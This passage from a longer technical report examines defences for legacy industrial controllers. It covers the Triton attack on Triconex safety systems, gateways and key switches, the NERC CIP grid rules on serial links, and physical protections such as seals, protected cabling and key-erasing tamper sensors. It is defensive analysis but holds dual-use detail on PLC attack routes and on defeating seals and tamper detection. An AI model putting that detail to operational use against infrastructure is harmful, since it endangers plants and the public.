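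A **link authenticator** would have passed the malicious program, because the program came from the authorised engineering computer. It would have kept out other machines on the network, which is useful when the protocol has no authentication of its own. Later Triconex models check signatures on new programs, but ICS-CERT calls this a stopgap at best. The signing certificates are stored on the engineering computer, so an attacker who controls that computer could sign a malicious program too.

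**Command filter.** A filter directly in front of the controller could have refused all programming messages outside agreed maintenance periods. That would probably have prevented the infection if staff had closed the period on time, but they had failed to turn the controller's key back. Blocking Triton after an infection is harder because it took its instructions from a routine type of message. The filter would have to check the contents of these messages, and Dragos warns that attackers could easily switch to another type.

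A program verifier like TSV checks what a program does to the outputs. Triton's first program didn't need to affect the outputs, so it could have satisfied every property about valves and pumps while it rewrote the firmware. A verifier would have been reliable only if it rejected any program containing machine code it couldn't translate.

A verifier cannot protect a controller whose firmware attackers have changed, as McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge, because the controller no longer has to run the program that the verifier approved. Triton's attackers could also change the program directly in memory, without an upload for the verifier to check.

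A filter between the controller and the actuator is usually the one that still helps when an attacker controls the PLC, but it would have done little on the safety controller's own wires. A disabled safety system causes harm by not sending the shutdown signal. A filter can block a bad signal, but it can't detect a missing one unless it has its own sensors, which would make it a second safety system. The filter makes more sense on the ordinary controller's wires, where an attacker would have to send the commands that push the process out of its limits.

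### The key switch

ICS-CERT explains that a Triconex controller accepts new programs only when its key is in the PROGRAM position, not in RUN or REMOTE. The key switch is about as simple as a gate can be, and malware on the network can't turn it. It adds no cost on controllers that already have one, which can include very old models.

But staff have to turn the key back after each change, and ICS-CERT acknowledges that some plants reprogram their safety systems often. The standard advice, repeated in ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), is to keep controllers in locked cabinets and show an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in PROGRAM. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys. An alarm that relies on the controller to report the key's position could fail if an attacker has altered the firmware. A lamp wired to a separate contact on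 the switch would avoid this.

The key also doesn't stop an implant already installed. According to Dragos, Triton could change outputs and load new logic even after staff turned the key back to RUN. This suggests the switch is only an input that the firmware reads, so altered firmware can ignore it. A switch that physically disconnected the memory's write circuit would protect the controller much better, but it wouldn't be easy to add to an old one.

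Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* reports two flaws in the plug-in communication module that connects a Triconex controller to Ethernet. The module has its own operating system, and both flaws work even with the key in RUN. One lets an attacker put the module out of service. The other, which is more dangerous, lets an attacker replace the module's software. Malware could then wait on the module until an engineer turns the key for a legitimate update, and load itself into the main processors. The copy on the module could also hide the changes from the engineering software and the operators' screens.

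Dragos thinks other makers' safety controllers with plug-in Ethernet modules are probably open to similar attacks. The manufacturer had already fixed the Triconex flaws but hadn't documented them, so owners had little reason to arrange an outage to install the update.

An external gateway would help here. Both flaws are in undocumented network services, and Dragos recommends a firewall that lets only the engineering computer connect, and only through the documented protocols. Such a firewall needs only a few rules and no information about the process. An attacker who controls the engineering computer could still use the documented protocols, but the key does work for those protocols.

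ICS-CERT and Dragos's Triton analysis treat the REMOTE key position as equivalent to RUN, but Dragos's analysis of the module warns that waiting malware could attack in either REMOTE or PROGRAM. Owners who can manage without REMOTE should therefore keep the key in RUN.

### Watching the controller from inside

A gateway can inspect only the traffic on its own cable, so firmware tampering is easier to detect from within the controller. The Triconex controller continuously checks its firmware and program for changes. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019), the malware turned off the check that compares the running firmware with the original. The plant was lucky that another check failed. Voting among three processors protects well against a random fault in one of them, but if the same malicious code runs correctly on all three, their outputs will match.

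It is also hard to detect an infection by querying the controller. Dragos, whose own analysis of Triton required a soldering iron, concludes that malware in this position could intercept every interface an ordinary user has, and that the only way to uncover a permanent implant would be to take the controller apart.

Triton's weakness was that it existed only in working memory. The permanent copy of the firmware is in a chip that the malware can't change, so cutting the power removes the malware, along with most of the evidence. Owners could therefore restart each safety controller during planned outages as an easy precaution, but this would achieve little if the engineering computer were still infected and the key were still in PROGRAM.

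A more reliable monitor would be independent of the processor it monitors. The processors and plug-in modules of a large controller exchange data over a shared set of connections called the backplane. A monitoring card in a spare slot could copy this traffic to a separate computer without requesting data from the processor. During Stuxnet's speed attack, such a card should have captured commands for 1,410 Hz on their way to the communication modules while the memory that supplied the screens still contained normal speeds. With Triton, it would probably have captured the arrival of an unscheduled program, but not the firmware changes, which took place inside the processors.

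Legacy equipment makes this difficult. The controller needs a free slot, someone has to work out the manufacturer's proprietary backplane format, and a faulty or compromised card could disturb the controller it is meant to protect. The card would only raise an alarm, like the passive network monitors that Byrne and colleagues tested.

### Keeping the safety system separate

Since a gateway can't do much about a compromised engineering computer, the owner has to make that computer hard to reach. Dragos's 2017 report compares several layouts:

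- **Shared network.** The safety controllers are on the same network as the ordinary ones. This saves wiring and lets both systems share sensor readings, but an intruder on any computer there can try to program the safety controller.
- **Read-only firewall.** The safety controllers and their engineering computer are behind a filter that lets readings out and blocks programming and writes to the safety outputs. An engineer has to go to the computer in person to change the logic.
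- **Data diode.** Readings leave through a one-way link, and no message can enter over the network.
- **Complete separation.** The two systems share nothing, so the ordinary controllers lose the safety sensors' readings.

The diode is probably the best of these options for most plants, and the FBI also recommends a one-way gateway where other systems need the data. Complete separation would keep the safety sensors' readings from ordinary controllers, and those readings could help them avoid the blind-trust faults that Dong and colleagues found.

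The inconvenience of the read-only firewall and the diode is small, because safety logic changes much less often than ordinary control logic.

Network separation doesn't keep out malware carried on a USB stick. Stuxnet used removable drives to reach computers that weren't connected to any network. The FBI advises scanning every drive before use, but no major antivirus product recognised Triton when it appeared. Dragos suggests letting the engineering computer run only approved programs. This is more practical than on an office computer because the engineering computer's software rarely changes.

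Old safety controllers will probably stay exposed for a long time. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a new version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. According to ICS-CERT, since February 2019 the company has checked controllers for Triton only if the customer has a support contract. Owners of the oldest equipment may well not have such a contract.

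### Attacks in 2026

Triton's developers needed specialised knowledge and access to the same model of controller as their target. Recent attackers have found easier targets in PLCs that owners have connected to the internet. In April 2026, the FBI, CISA and NSA reported in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* that attackers had disrupted PLCs in several sectors. The attackers tampered with project files, which contain a PLC's program and settings, and falsified the data on operators' screens. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Iranian Hackers Target Siemens and Schneider Industrial Systems* that the targets included equipment from both manufacturers.

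Like Stuxnet, these attacks altered programs and misled operators, but a gateway would have been much more likely to stop them. If the attackers connected straight from the internet, an authenticator would have rejected them because they weren't using an authorised computer. The authenticator would not have helped if they had first taken over the owner's engineering station.

In July the FBI, CISA and NSA added guidance on finding malicious changes in reusable code modules. Dantas and colleagues' logic bombs were in similar places. A program verifier therefore has to check the contents of every module, including ones that engineers have used for years and no longer read.

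In August 2026 NSA, CISA and FBI warned of a separate campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, the family that Stuxnet attacked. The attackers search the internet for exposed PLCs and use AI-generated attack scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The advisory describes reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, not sabotage. But Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the agencies call it an active threat and say that exploiting poorly protected PLCs could damage equipment or cause safety incidents.

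The disguise might fool a person looking at a list of running programs, but it would not get a write command past a filter that allows monitoring tools only to read, because the filter checks the message and not the program's name. The script could still read everything a monitoring tool may read, which is useful to someone planning an attack. An owner can limit this by letting each tool read only the values it needs.

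## Connections the gateway does not see: serial links and the US grid rules

A rule that lets a monitoring tool read but not write works only on the cable where the owner has installed the filter. Most industrial sites have other electronic ways in, and each unguarded one breaks Anderson's condition that the system always invoke the guard:

- Serial lines, such as a leased telephone line that predates the plant's network and now serves as a backup.
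- Modems for remote fault diagnosis.
- Maintenance laptops, which a technician plugs into the controller's service port, behind the gateway.
- Handheld configurators, which a technician clips onto the wires of a sensor or valve to change its range or calibration. A wrong setting gives the PLC a false reading that looks normal.
- Remote access for suppliers, sometimes over a connection that the supplier installed along with the machine.

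The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American power grid specify in unusual detail which of these connections must be protected. NERC writes the standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and makes them mandatory. For over a decade, they have treated serial lines very differently from ordinary network connections.

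### What counts as a connection

The CIP standards protect computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A utility can't leave one out because it has a spare. FERC (2025) explains that each system counts as high, medium or low impact, depending on what the equipment around it does and how much risk it could pose to the grid. Large control centres are typically high impact and major substations medium. Most systems are low impact and have far fewer rules to meet.

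The other test is the type of connection. Messages in a routable protocol, such as IP, can pass from one network to another, so a computer in another country may be able to reach the device. A message on a plain serial line reaches only the equipment on that line.

NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) lists the old and new wording of the main terms side by side. In the old wording, an electronic security perimeter is the logical border around a network to which grid systems connect using a routable protocol. Routable traffic may cross it only at an electronic access point, usually a port on a firewall. External routable connectivity means that somebody outside the perimeter can reach a system inside it over a two-way routable connection. A data diode should therefore take a system out of this category, because it passes traffic only one way.

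Many of the requirements for medium-impact systems apply only to those with external routable connectivity. Two substations with identical relays (the devices that open breakers during a fault) can therefore face quite different requirements if one uses an IP network and the other a serial line.

### A step back from version 3

Version 5 of the standards tied perimeters much more closely to routable protocols, and in 2013 Parker, of the industry security group EnergySec, called the change a step backwards. Version 3 had required an access point for "any externally connected communication end point" that terminated at a device inside the perimeter, and gave dial-up modems as an example. A 2012 compliance report called it a common error to think that only routable networks needed access points.

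Suppose fifty substations send data over serial lines to a computer inside a control centre's perimeter. Under version 3 of the US grid rules, the utility had to treat the end of each line as an access point. Under version 5 it doesn't, because that version defines an access point as an interface that allows routable traffic.

How much protection this removed is unclear. Parker describes the old duty as "control, or at least the declaration" of an access point, so some utilities may have done little more than list their serial lines. Even a list is useful, though, because a utility can't protect a line it has forgotten. Version 3 was also not strict throughout, because routable connectivity already helped determine which devices the standards covered.

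Dial-up modems still have their own rule, which requires authentication where the equipment supports it. Permanent leased serial lines have no equivalent rule, although they can carry the same commands. Modems are also becoming harder to detect. Folkerth (2026), in *CIP low impact from the ground up*, notes that wireless connections are easier to install than land lines and harder to detect. Folkerth works for ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

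### Relays behind a converter

Version 5 left a difficult case between equipment that uses a routable protocol and equipment that doesn't. In many substations, the control centre's network connection ends at a remote terminal unit (RTU), a computer that collects readings and passes on commands. The relays connect to the RTU by serial cable. They don't use a routable protocol, but commands from a routable network can still reach them through the RTU.

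Alrich (2014), a consultant who writes about the standards, had believed for four years that if an RTU had external routable connectivity, so did every device attached to it. A customer disagreed. NERC's 2010 guidance treated serial devices as having it only if they used a routable connection to communicate outside the perimeter. Alrich then settled on a narrower test, under which a relay has external routable connectivity if it communicates with the outside through the RTU. The question then became what "communicates" means, and in particular whether the RTU simply translates incoming messages.

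The distinction also makes sense for security. A simple translator repackages "open breaker 7" and delivers it to the relay, much as a cable would. An RTU with its own program can check the message against the commands it allows, then issue a new command. An intruder is then limited to the commands the RTU supports, unless they take over the RTU itself.

According to Alrich (2017), NERC and its regional bodies made it fairly clear that a converter alone was not enough to break external routable connectivity. But the standards themselves remained unclear. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) describes how an advisory group passed the problem to the team revising the standards. A relay with only a serial port could count as having no perimeter and no external routable connectivity, even though an engineer could log in to it from another city.

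### The case for leaving serial links out

The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell tried to settle a related question about converters that carry automatic messages between a substation and a control centre. It proposed that a converter between a transmission owner's medium-impact system and an operator's system should either sit inside a perimeter or enforce an authentication break, a point where the connection stops until the sender has proved its identity. Bennett (2025), writing as chair of NERC's Standards Committee, reports that the committee received the firm's first request in January 2022. The industry commented on a revised version in March 2023, the drafting team reviewed those comments in April 2025, and the committee rejected the proposal that June.

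NERC's *Consideration of Comments* gives the drafting team's reasons. Serial cables don't carry routable protocols, so they need neither a perimeter nor an access point, even when a cable enters a substation or control centre and ends at a converter. The team also found that the proposal had not clearly defined the risk to the grid. It added that utilities may already classify a converter as a critical device if they think it is one, but don't have to.

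There are also practical arguments. An attacker on the internet can't send anything to a true serial line without first taking over the equipment at one end or tapping the circuit. Most products that detect malicious traffic work only with IP. Relays that trip breakers must act too quickly for a slow check, and many serial devices would need new hardware to do anything more.

The team's first reason is circular. Perimeters cover only routable protocols because version 5 defined them that way, and that definition is not evidence about whether a serial line is dangerous. The complaint about an undefined risk is fairer, because the proposal described the risk in only one sentence. According to the proposal, a compromised converter threatens the systems connected to it because it collects serial traffic going from substations to the control centre.

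Better evidence was available from the 2015 attack in Ukraine, in which the attackers disabled substation gateways of this kind, and from Balduzzi and colleagues, who had shown how badly such translators can handle malformed messages. Serial lines also carry messages in both directions, so an intruder in an unstaffed substation can send malformed replies to a computer in the control centre, which may accept whatever arrives on that port without checking it. The inline authenticators described earlier would help against forged messages on the line, but not against an intruder who feeds messages into the authenticator at the substation.

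A line that looks serial at the substation may have carried its traffic over IP for part of the route, as one comment to NERC (2023) pointed out. Burns & McDonnell reports that many utilities already carry serial control data across IP networks, and that moving the data to native IP can change which CIP requirements apply. This gives utilities a reason to keep old protocols, since a newer protocol with proper authentication could bring more compliance work than an old one that lacks it.

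### Order 919 and the new definitions

In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards, four new definitions and 18 revised ones in Order No. 919. The changes were mainly meant to accommodate virtualization, in which several software-based computers share one physical machine, but the revised definitions also cover part of the gap for serial links.

"Interactive remote access" now includes a person reaching a grid system over a two-way routable connection that the utility converts to a non-routable protocol. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2022) describes the typical case. A utility connects a relay's serial port to a terminal server, a box that makes serial ports available over a network, so that an engineer can log in to the relay without driving to the substation. Under the new standards, the engineer must first go through a separate login system, with a protected session and multi-factor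 authentication. This rule applies even if the relay has no perimeter of its own.

The definition of access control systems also changed. It now includes equipment outside a perimeter that the utility uses to convert routable traffic to non-routable traffic for a grid system. This brings these converters into the standards, although the drafting team for the other project had refused to make them critical devices. The definition creates no duties by itself, because those depend on which systems each requirement lists.

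For a relay in a medium-impact substation, the main paths come out like this:

| Path to the relay | What the revised standards require |
|---|---|
| Network connection | Pass only necessary traffic, and record why it is necessary |
| Dial-up modem | Authenticate the caller, if the system can |
| Engineer logging in through a terminal server | Separate login system, protected session, multi-factor authentication |
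| Technician's laptop | Precautions against malicious code |
| Automatic commands over a leased serial line | No perimeter control |
| Trip signals between relays on a routable network | No perimeter control where the delay would stop them working |

Automatic traffic is the largest remaining gap. The remote access rules don't cover communication between systems, because a program can't type in a code from a token. They also don't cover operators working inside one of the utility's own perimeters. An intruder who takes over a control centre's computer can therefore send commands through the converter to the relay without going through the new login system.

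The utility's duty also stops at its own equipment. If another company's control centre supplies a serial cable to the substation, the utility doesn't have to find out what happens to the data further along. The other company has to protect any remote access over its own routable section, but neither company has to check the whole route.

The exemption for trip signals is easier to defend, because a slow firewall could delay them past their 3-millisecond limit. NERC does not extend the exemption to a control centre's routine polling.

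The rule for laptops covers serial connections, which makes the treatment of permanent serial lines look odder. A laptop counts as a "transient" device if it can transfer executable code and stays connected for 30 consecutive days or less, whether by Ethernet, serial cable, USB or Bluetooth. Technicians often need 32-bit software and an old operating system to configure old equipment, and run both in a virtual machine on a modern laptop. NERC's drafting team decided to treat the virtual machine as part of the laptop, so that staff don't have to sign out each one separately. This makes administrative sense, but a technician could carry an infected virtual machine from one substation to the next and connect it behind the gateway at each. A handheld configurator that changes settings but can't transfer code probably falls outside the definition of a transient device.

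These changes take effect on 1 July 2028. NERC's plan sets the date as the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after FERC's order took effect. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, so the 24 months end on 26 May 2028 and the next quarter begins on 1 July. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) and *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, give the same date. Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, gives 1 April 2028 instead.

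### Devices that cannot comply

Some equipment can't meet a rule that applies to it. In 2008 FERC created technical feasibility exceptions so that utilities would not have to scrap long-lived equipment early. A utility had to apply for approval, explain why the device couldn't comply, describe its alternative protection and plan how to end the exception.

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the full text of Order 919, replaces this process with the phrase "per system capability". It takes the place of "technically feasible" in nine requirements and appears in six more that previously had no exception. If a utility can demonstrate that a system cannot perform a required action, it chooses an equally effective alternative without applying to anyone. NERC's example is a "black box" device whose firmware allows few configuration changes.

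Utilities wanted the change because the old process was slow. A utility that installed another door controller of a type that already had an exception had to seek approval again, citing the same reasons and the same protection. The same thing often happened with satellite clocks. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, warned that replacing old equipment immediately could break compatibility with other systems.

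FERC accepted that some exception was necessary but objected that nobody would know how often utilities used this one, except through audits. The duty to provide alternative protection also appeared only in NERC's petition and comments, not in the standards or the glossary. FERC therefore ordered NERC to do three things:

1. Write clear criteria for when a utility may use the exception, what it must document, and its duty to provide alternative protection.
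2. Make utilities report each use, including the requirement concerned, the reason and the alternative.
3. Send FERC an annual report with anonymized totals, broken down by requirement and region, and a discussion of the types of equipment and protection involved.

FERC did not bring back advance approval. The criteria must be ready for utilities that adopt the standards early, and the first early adoption date was in late November 2026. The first annual report is due 12 months after the standards become mandatory, so it would be due in July 2029.

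Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) advises utilities to keep evidence of the device's limits, the alternative they chose and how well that alternative works. For gateways, evidence of how well they work matters most. A gateway that authenticates users is an obvious alternative for a relay that can't check passwords, but a utility might also propose a locked door and a logbook. Until NERC's criteria define an acceptable alternative, an auditor has little basis for preferring the gateway.

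The annual totals will probably also understate how much incapable equipment there is. A utility needs an exception only from a rule that applies, so the totals won't include a relay on a leased serial line that no perimeter rule covers, however little security it has.

### Low-impact sites

Attackers may find it easier to damage the grid through many small sites at once than through one large control centre. FERC approved a stricter standard for low-impact systems, CIP-003-11, on the same day as Order 919. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2029, and FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) counts 1,673 companies that will have to comply.

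For routable connections into a site, these companies must:

- allow only necessary traffic in and out;
- detect suspected malicious communications in both directions;
- authenticate each user before granting access to the network, and protect passwords and similar information on the way;
- identify suppliers' remote access and be able to turn it off.

Dial-up connections need authentication "per system capability". The rule again excludes serial lines, along with time-sensitive signals between protection systems and traffic that stays within the site.

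Two members of the public objected that the standard requires companies to detect intruders but sets no deadlines for responding, and that it does too little to stop an intruder moving from a small site to a more important one. FERC approved it unchanged, noting that companies already need incident response plans and that NERC has further work under way. It estimated that the standard would cost each small company about $34,000, including paperwork, which looks low for a company with dozens of remote sites. Folkerth warns that even a three-year deadline may be tight because equipment can take a long time to arrive.

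The supplier controls are probably the most useful part for legacy equipment, since a supplier's connection often leads directly to the controller. Folkerth expects auditors to interpret "vendor" broadly, and recommends including contractors unless the company vets, trains and equips them as it does its own staff. The new standard defines "user" just as loosely, and Folkerth thinks it could mean one person, a whole operations centre, an automated system or an AI agent. An executive order on foreign-made grid equipment, signed in August 2026, also covers suppliers' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026).

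The standard doesn't require any of these controls to examine what a command does. A company usually describes permitted traffic by network address, protocol and port number, and must give a reason for each entry. Folkerth's example of an adequate reason is that port 20000 carries DNP3 to a data-recording computer at the control centre. A firewall with only that rule would pass every DNP3 message between the two addresses, including a command to open a breaker if the equipment at the site accepts one. Blocking that command would take an additional filter.

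## Physical access: local controls, removal and tamper protection

Checking every command on every cable would not prevent people from operating the equipment physically. Someone standing next to a breaker can usually open it by hand, without sending any message for a gateway to inspect.

### Controls on the machine

The tank's inlet valve has a handwheel. Valves that run on compressed air often have a manual override, a small button or lever that lets the air in without a signal from the PLC. A typical motor starter has a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto". In "auto" the PLC starts and stops the pump, and in "hand" the pump runs regardless of the PLC. Many motor drives also have a keypad for setting the speed, so a filter on the cable that blocks commands above 1,500 rpm doesn't limit the speed a person can set at the drive.

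Plants need local controls for when the electronics fail. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Technicians also have to run a pump while standing next to it, for example to check after a repair that it turns the right way.

Safety practice requires many local controls to protect people working on the machine. When a pump's local switch is set to "off", for example, the PLC can't start the pump. Before servicing a machine, US workplace rules also require workers to lock off its energy at a device that physically interrupts it, such as a disconnect switch. A push button or selector switch doesn't qualify, because it acts only through the control circuit. Emergency stops must also work regardless of what the control system is doing. An owner therefore can't replace these controls with a gateway that approves every movement.

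The "hand" position and the handwheel are more of a problem than the stop controls because they can start an operation. An owner can padlock both and wire a contact on the switch to an alarm at the control centre, so that staff there find out if somebody selects "hand" when nobody has a work permit. The drawback of padlocks is that in a flood, somebody has to find the key before they can operate the equipment by hand.

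### Taking the gateway out

A gateway is as easy to remove as it is to install, and the PLC then works as it did before. Removal may be innocent. A technician who faces a failed gateway at three in the morning will be tempted to reconnect the old cable, and may never refit the gateway. Others deliberately bypass it, as buyers of bypass kits for cars do.

If somebody removes the receiving box of a YASIR pair, the control centre loses contact with the site, so staff will know that something is wrong. But if somebody removes a command filter that passes messages unchanged and joins the two cables, the operator's screen works normally and nobody at the control centre can tell that the filter is gone. The filter should therefore send the centre a signed status message every few seconds, with an alarm if the messages stop. A power cut would set off the same alarm, so somebody still has to go to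 the site to check.

How much any physical protection helps depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder who plans to leave a device on the cable for later use cares a great deal whether an inspector finds a broken lock the next day, but one who wants to open the valve that night does not.

### Guarding the cable

Governments have a similar problem with classified data that has to travel unencrypted through a building where not everybody has clearance. The US rules are in CNSS's *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, also known as CNSSI 7003. CNSS puts the emphasis on detecting an attempt to reach the cable, not on preventing one. For the more exposed routes, it allows five ways of running a cable:

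| Type | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Hardened | Steel tube or ducting with every joint sealed all round, usually 2.5 cm clear of the wall so that an inspector can see behind it |
| Buried | 1 m deep on land the owner controls, and normally inside concrete where the threat is higher |
| Suspended | At least 5 m above the ground between buildings, lit at night |
| Alarmed | An alarm that sounds in an office with staff day and night, and guards who can respond within 15 minutes |
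| Continuously viewed | Somebody watches it at all times |

Trained staff have to inspect the whole length of the first three at random times, up to four times a day, every day of the year. An alarmed cable needs no daily inspection, but someone has to test the alarm. STIG Viewer's security checklist *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (June 2026) still relies on the 2015 instruction and calls for a test at least weekly.

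These rules would be hard to apply at an unstaffed pumping station. For data classified Secret in a medium-threat area, CNSS requires two inspections a day, or 730 a year. If the station is an hour's drive away, driving there and back takes 1,460 hours a year, most of one person's working time. An alarm would remove the need for these visits, but the guards couldn't arrive within 15 minutes.

CNSS also bans such cables from areas without access control and requires encryption there. Encryption can't protect the legacy link, so the cheapest remedy is to shorten it. If the gateway sits in the same locked cabinet as the PLC, the unprotected cable can be 30 centimetres long, though the wires from the PLC to the valves still have to cross the plant.

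Detecting tampering also helps less when a line controls a valve than when it carries secrets. If inspectors find a tap on a classified cable, the users can stop sending and work out what has leaked. A forged "open" command takes effect within seconds, and the tank may overflow within 15 minutes.

One part of the CNSS rules would transfer well. Inspectors who have the equipment and skill record a cable's electrical characteristics at installation and compare them at later inspections. One measurement, time-domain reflectometry, sends a pulse down the line and times the echoes. A device spliced into the cable, the kind Kaniewski and colleagues found hardest to detect from the gateway, would probably change the echoes. The measurement needs no change to the PLC, but CNSS requires only one to four of these technical inspections a year.

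### Seals

A seal on the cabinet door is far cheaper. It is only meant to show afterwards that somebody got in, not to keep people out as a lock does.

Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, summarised 15 years of tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory. To defeat a seal, a tester had to open it and then close it again, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the inspection procedure showing anything wrong. The team defeated all 244 seals that it studied in detail, including ones for nuclear applications. These are the figures for the fastest attack on each seal:

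| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Extra cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The attack times are for one well-practised person, and the practice often took much longer than devising the attack. The team developed 393 attacks but put only 7 per cent of them through rigorous blind tests with the people who use or inspect the seals. For 34 per cent, it had no user to ask and relied on its own judgement. Even so, the real figures would have to be very different before a seal delayed an intruder by much.

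Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds to the average attack time. Changing how seals are used helps more, since 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, many of them better ways of fitting and inspecting the seal.

New Jersey's voting machines show how hard it is to manage tamper seals in practice. According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, poll workers failed to record the seals' serial numbers about half the time. The cover over the circuit board had a place for a seal but no seal. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist who examined the machines as an expert witness in a lawsuit, guessed that a repairer had removed it to change the batteries and nobody had fitted a new one.

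New Jersey responded by adding more seals to its voting machines. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* describes how Appel, who had never tried to defeat a seal before, bought samples from about 50 cents each and could defeat every type after roughly a day's work. The state switched to different seals in January 2009, and according to Freedom to Tinker, Appel defeated those within a day or two. Schneier's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011) reprints the abstract of Appel's paper on the case, which describes the state's procedures as "not at all effective".

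Johnston also testified, arguing that a seal is no better than the procedures for choosing, storing, fitting, recording and inspecting it. The judge agreed and in 2010 ordered the state to write such procedures. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, as of 2011* reports that the court found the state's first two attempts inadequate and hadn't ruled on the third by March 2011.

Inspecting seals costs more than buying them. Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say* puts the cost of inspection at over $100,000 per election for 10,000 voting machines, or more than $10 a machine. At that rate, a company that inspected 1,000 gateway cabinets weekly would pay more than $520,000 a year, not including travel. Technicians also sometimes forget to replace seals after opening cabinets to change batteries.

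Johnston thinks ordinary seals have a basic design flaw. They have to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector comes, which gives an intruder time to hide it. Johnston's team built nearly two dozen prototypes of what it called "anti-evidence" seals. Each one stores a piece of information when installed and erases it immediately when opened. The inspector checks that the information is still there, and an intruder has nothing to hide or repair.

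### Boxes that erase their keys

Secure hardware for storing cryptographic keys works in much the same way. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the device erases its keys, which engineers call zeroisation. The main US standard for such hardware, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019), from a company that tests such products, summarises the physical requirements:

- Level 1 asks only for production-grade components.
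- Level 2 adds an opaque covering and visible evidence of tampering.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or coating, and a response when somebody opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires an envelope that detects tampering, as well as protection against deliberately induced faults.

AMD's *Physical Security*, a guide to the FIPS 140 standard, explains that a device should respond to tampering by immediately erasing all unprotected keys, and that level 4 extends tamper detection to the entire enclosure. Under NIST's schedule, certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 moved to a historical list after 21 September 2026, so anyone buying a gateway now should look for FIPS 140-3 certification.

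A level 3 device may have only a switch under its lid. At level 4, manufacturers surround the electronics with a fine mesh of conductors, so that drilling through it breaks a circuit. The mesh is expensive and can't be opened for repair and resealed. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that also suits larger cases and equipment already in use. One antenna inside a metal case sends a radio signal to another. The signal bounces off everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting an object changes the received signal. The device compares each measurement with a reference recorded when it was trusted, and erases the keys if the difference is too large.

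For ten days, Staat and colleagues had a robot push needles 1 millimetre thick through holes in the lid of a working server, to a depth of 40 millimetres. With the threshold set so that no normal measurement would count as tampering, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 test holes, and a cheap radio chip detected it at 90 to 108. An intruder who opened the case would cause a much larger change, so even the cheap chip looks good enough for a roadside cabinet.

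False alarms are the bigger worry. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with thinner needles at 250 positions in a desktop computer. The system missed none with a signal 7 GHz wide, but a signal that wide can break radio regulations. With a 20 MHz signal, it missed 77.2 per cent. When the threshold was set with the fan off, 83 per cent of normal measurements counted as tampering once the fan was on. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 per cent of the needles.

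To fix this, the researchers added a panel of 64 small electronic reflectors and adjusted them until the fan hardly affected the signal. With the original threshold, false alarms fell to 2.4 per cent and misses to 20 per cent. That is still far too many false alarms for a device that erases its keys. At the four measurements a second that Staat and colleagues' laboratory instrument took, it would wipe them within about ten seconds on average. A gateway would need the threshold that gave no false alarms in the test, at which the improved system missed 22.8 per cent of the needles.

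The panel also helps against an attacker who builds a copy of the case, works out how the intrusion will change the signal, and transmits a second signal to cancel the change. If the panel's setting is random and secret, the attacker can't calculate the cancelling signal. At the best frequencies, fewer than 10 per cent of such attacks went undetected.

Neither team tested the range of conditions in a roadside cabinet, which may freeze in winter and get very hot in summer. Staat and colleagues add that the device must treat a loss of power as tampering, since somebody could have altered it while it was off. A flat backup battery would then trigger the same response as a break-in. CASA, the research cluster in Bochum behind the work, reports in *When the hardware traps criminals*, though, that an IT company already uses the method to protect components of critical infrastructure.

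### Why erasing the keys does not protect the valve

Suppose an intruder forces open the cabinet at the pumping station and the tamper protection works as designed, erasing the gateway's keys within a second. The gateway can no longer authenticate commands, so it stops passing them, and the control centre can't reach the PLC. The intruder can still reach it by connecting a laptop directly, because the PLC never used the keys.

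Zeroisation protects a machine only if the machine can't work without the keys:

| Device | What it uses the keys for | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Key store in a data centre | Everything it does | It is worthless to the thief |
| DNA synthesiser with a built-in checker | Approving each sequence | It makes nothing |
| Gateway | Authenticating commands | It passes no commands |
| Legacy PLC behind the gateway | Nothing | It accepts the next well-formed message |
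| Valve on a plain wire | Nothing | It opens at the right voltage |

Omohundro answered Dickson that machines can be made to refuse unsigned instructions, but this required tamper sensing to be "integrated into the core operation of the device". That is possible for a synthesiser that has not yet been designed, but a gateway is a separate box, and destroying its secrets does not disable the machine next to it.

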